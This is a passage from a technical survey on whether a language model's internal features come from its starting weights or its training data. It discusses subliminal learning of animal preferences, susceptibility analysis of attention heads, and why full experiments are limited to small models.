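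In another version of the experiment, the student wrote its own continuations of ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Preferences passed easily between models with different starting weights, data and sizes. The teacher's probabilities include probabilities for animal names, even where the text mentions no animal. A stricter version used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens. When the researchers also removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, almost no preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, though some still passed between copies of the same model. The easy transfer between different models may therefore have come largely from the animal names.

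The effect also depends on how researchers train the student. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best with corrections of rank 8 and the preference for eagles with rank 64, but neither transferred when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, so this limitation doesn't apply to every model. A failed transfer between two models may therefore mean only that the training settings were wrong.

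In subliminal learning, transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other, even between models of the same size and architecture. Sharing a feature is symmetric, so the strength of the transfer doesn't simply reflect what two models have in common. Subliminal learning is good evidence that starting weights have a lasting effect on a network, but weak evidence about whether they affect the features, the arrangement of the features or accidental links between tokens.

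### How components respond to a shift in the data

Retraining a model on slightly different data takes a lot of compute, but a method from statistical physics can estimate the result from a single model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantity called a susceptibility, which links one component of a network, such as an attention head, to one token in its context.

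To estimate it, researchers make many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss L low. Let φ be the rise in overall loss that comes from changing the weights of the head alone, and let ℓ be the loss on predicting the token y after the context x. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The value is negative if changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on the token y even more, in which case the head probably helps to predict y. A positive value suggests that the head makes y less likely, perhaps by raising the probability of another token.

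Suppose three equally likely changes raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the token's loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2 more than they raise the overall loss. The product of the overall increase and the token's extra increase averages 0.0267, and the product of their averages is 0.02, so the covariance is about 0.007 and χ is about −0.007.

The covariance also describes how the head would respond to a shift in the data. If the training data contained slightly more of this token in this context, the loss would become L + h(ℓ − L) for some small h. The statistical model gives weights w a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly low loss is favoured. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h gives −nβCov(φ, ℓ − L), which is nβχ. The susceptibility χ therefore measures the head's response without the need to retrain the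 model. It applies only to small shifts around one finished model, so it can't show what would have happened if the training data had lacked a topic from the beginning.

Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, trained on part of the Pile. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. When the researchers plotted them in two dimensions, tokens of the same kind, such as beginnings of words, numbers, or tokens that repeat an earlier sequence, lay together. One group consisted of spaces and line breaks, and it led the researchers to discover a structure for counting them.

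When the analysis was repeated on three more models with different starting weights and data orders, the same kinds of tokens tended to lie in the same parts of the plot, and the overall shape developed in a similar way. In earlier work on the four models, the heads that continue repeated sequences could also be identified from the pattern of susceptibilities.

These results support the idea that the data determine how a network divides up its work, but all four models learned from the same text, so the results fill only one cell of the experimental design. Much of the agreement may also concern very general structure, because a single direction accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the main model and roughly separated tokens that most heads promote from those that most heads suppress. Attention heads are also large components, so two models could assign the same work to their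 heads while using different features inside them.

### Why full designs are confined to small models

The minimal design needs eight training runs, and each run needs at least two SAEs to measure how repeatable the extraction is. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. On the same text, eight runs of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, would therefore take about 75 times as much computation as eight runs of a model with 160 million. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the computation required.

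Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions reconverge only in larger models. If features behave the same way, an experiment on models as small as 14 million parameters would exaggerate the influence of the starting weights. Running it at several sizes would show whether that influence shrinks as models grow, but would again multiply the computation required.

Researchers could match features in three of the four cells using existing models, without training a language model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) describes DataDecide, a collection in which the models with a billion parameters share an architecture and a training budget but learn from 25 different mixtures of text. Models trained on different mixtures from the same seed also share their starting weights. The OLMo models that Tang and colleagues used come from this collection. The fourth cell would require additional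 runs that keep the same starting weights and text and change only the order of the text.
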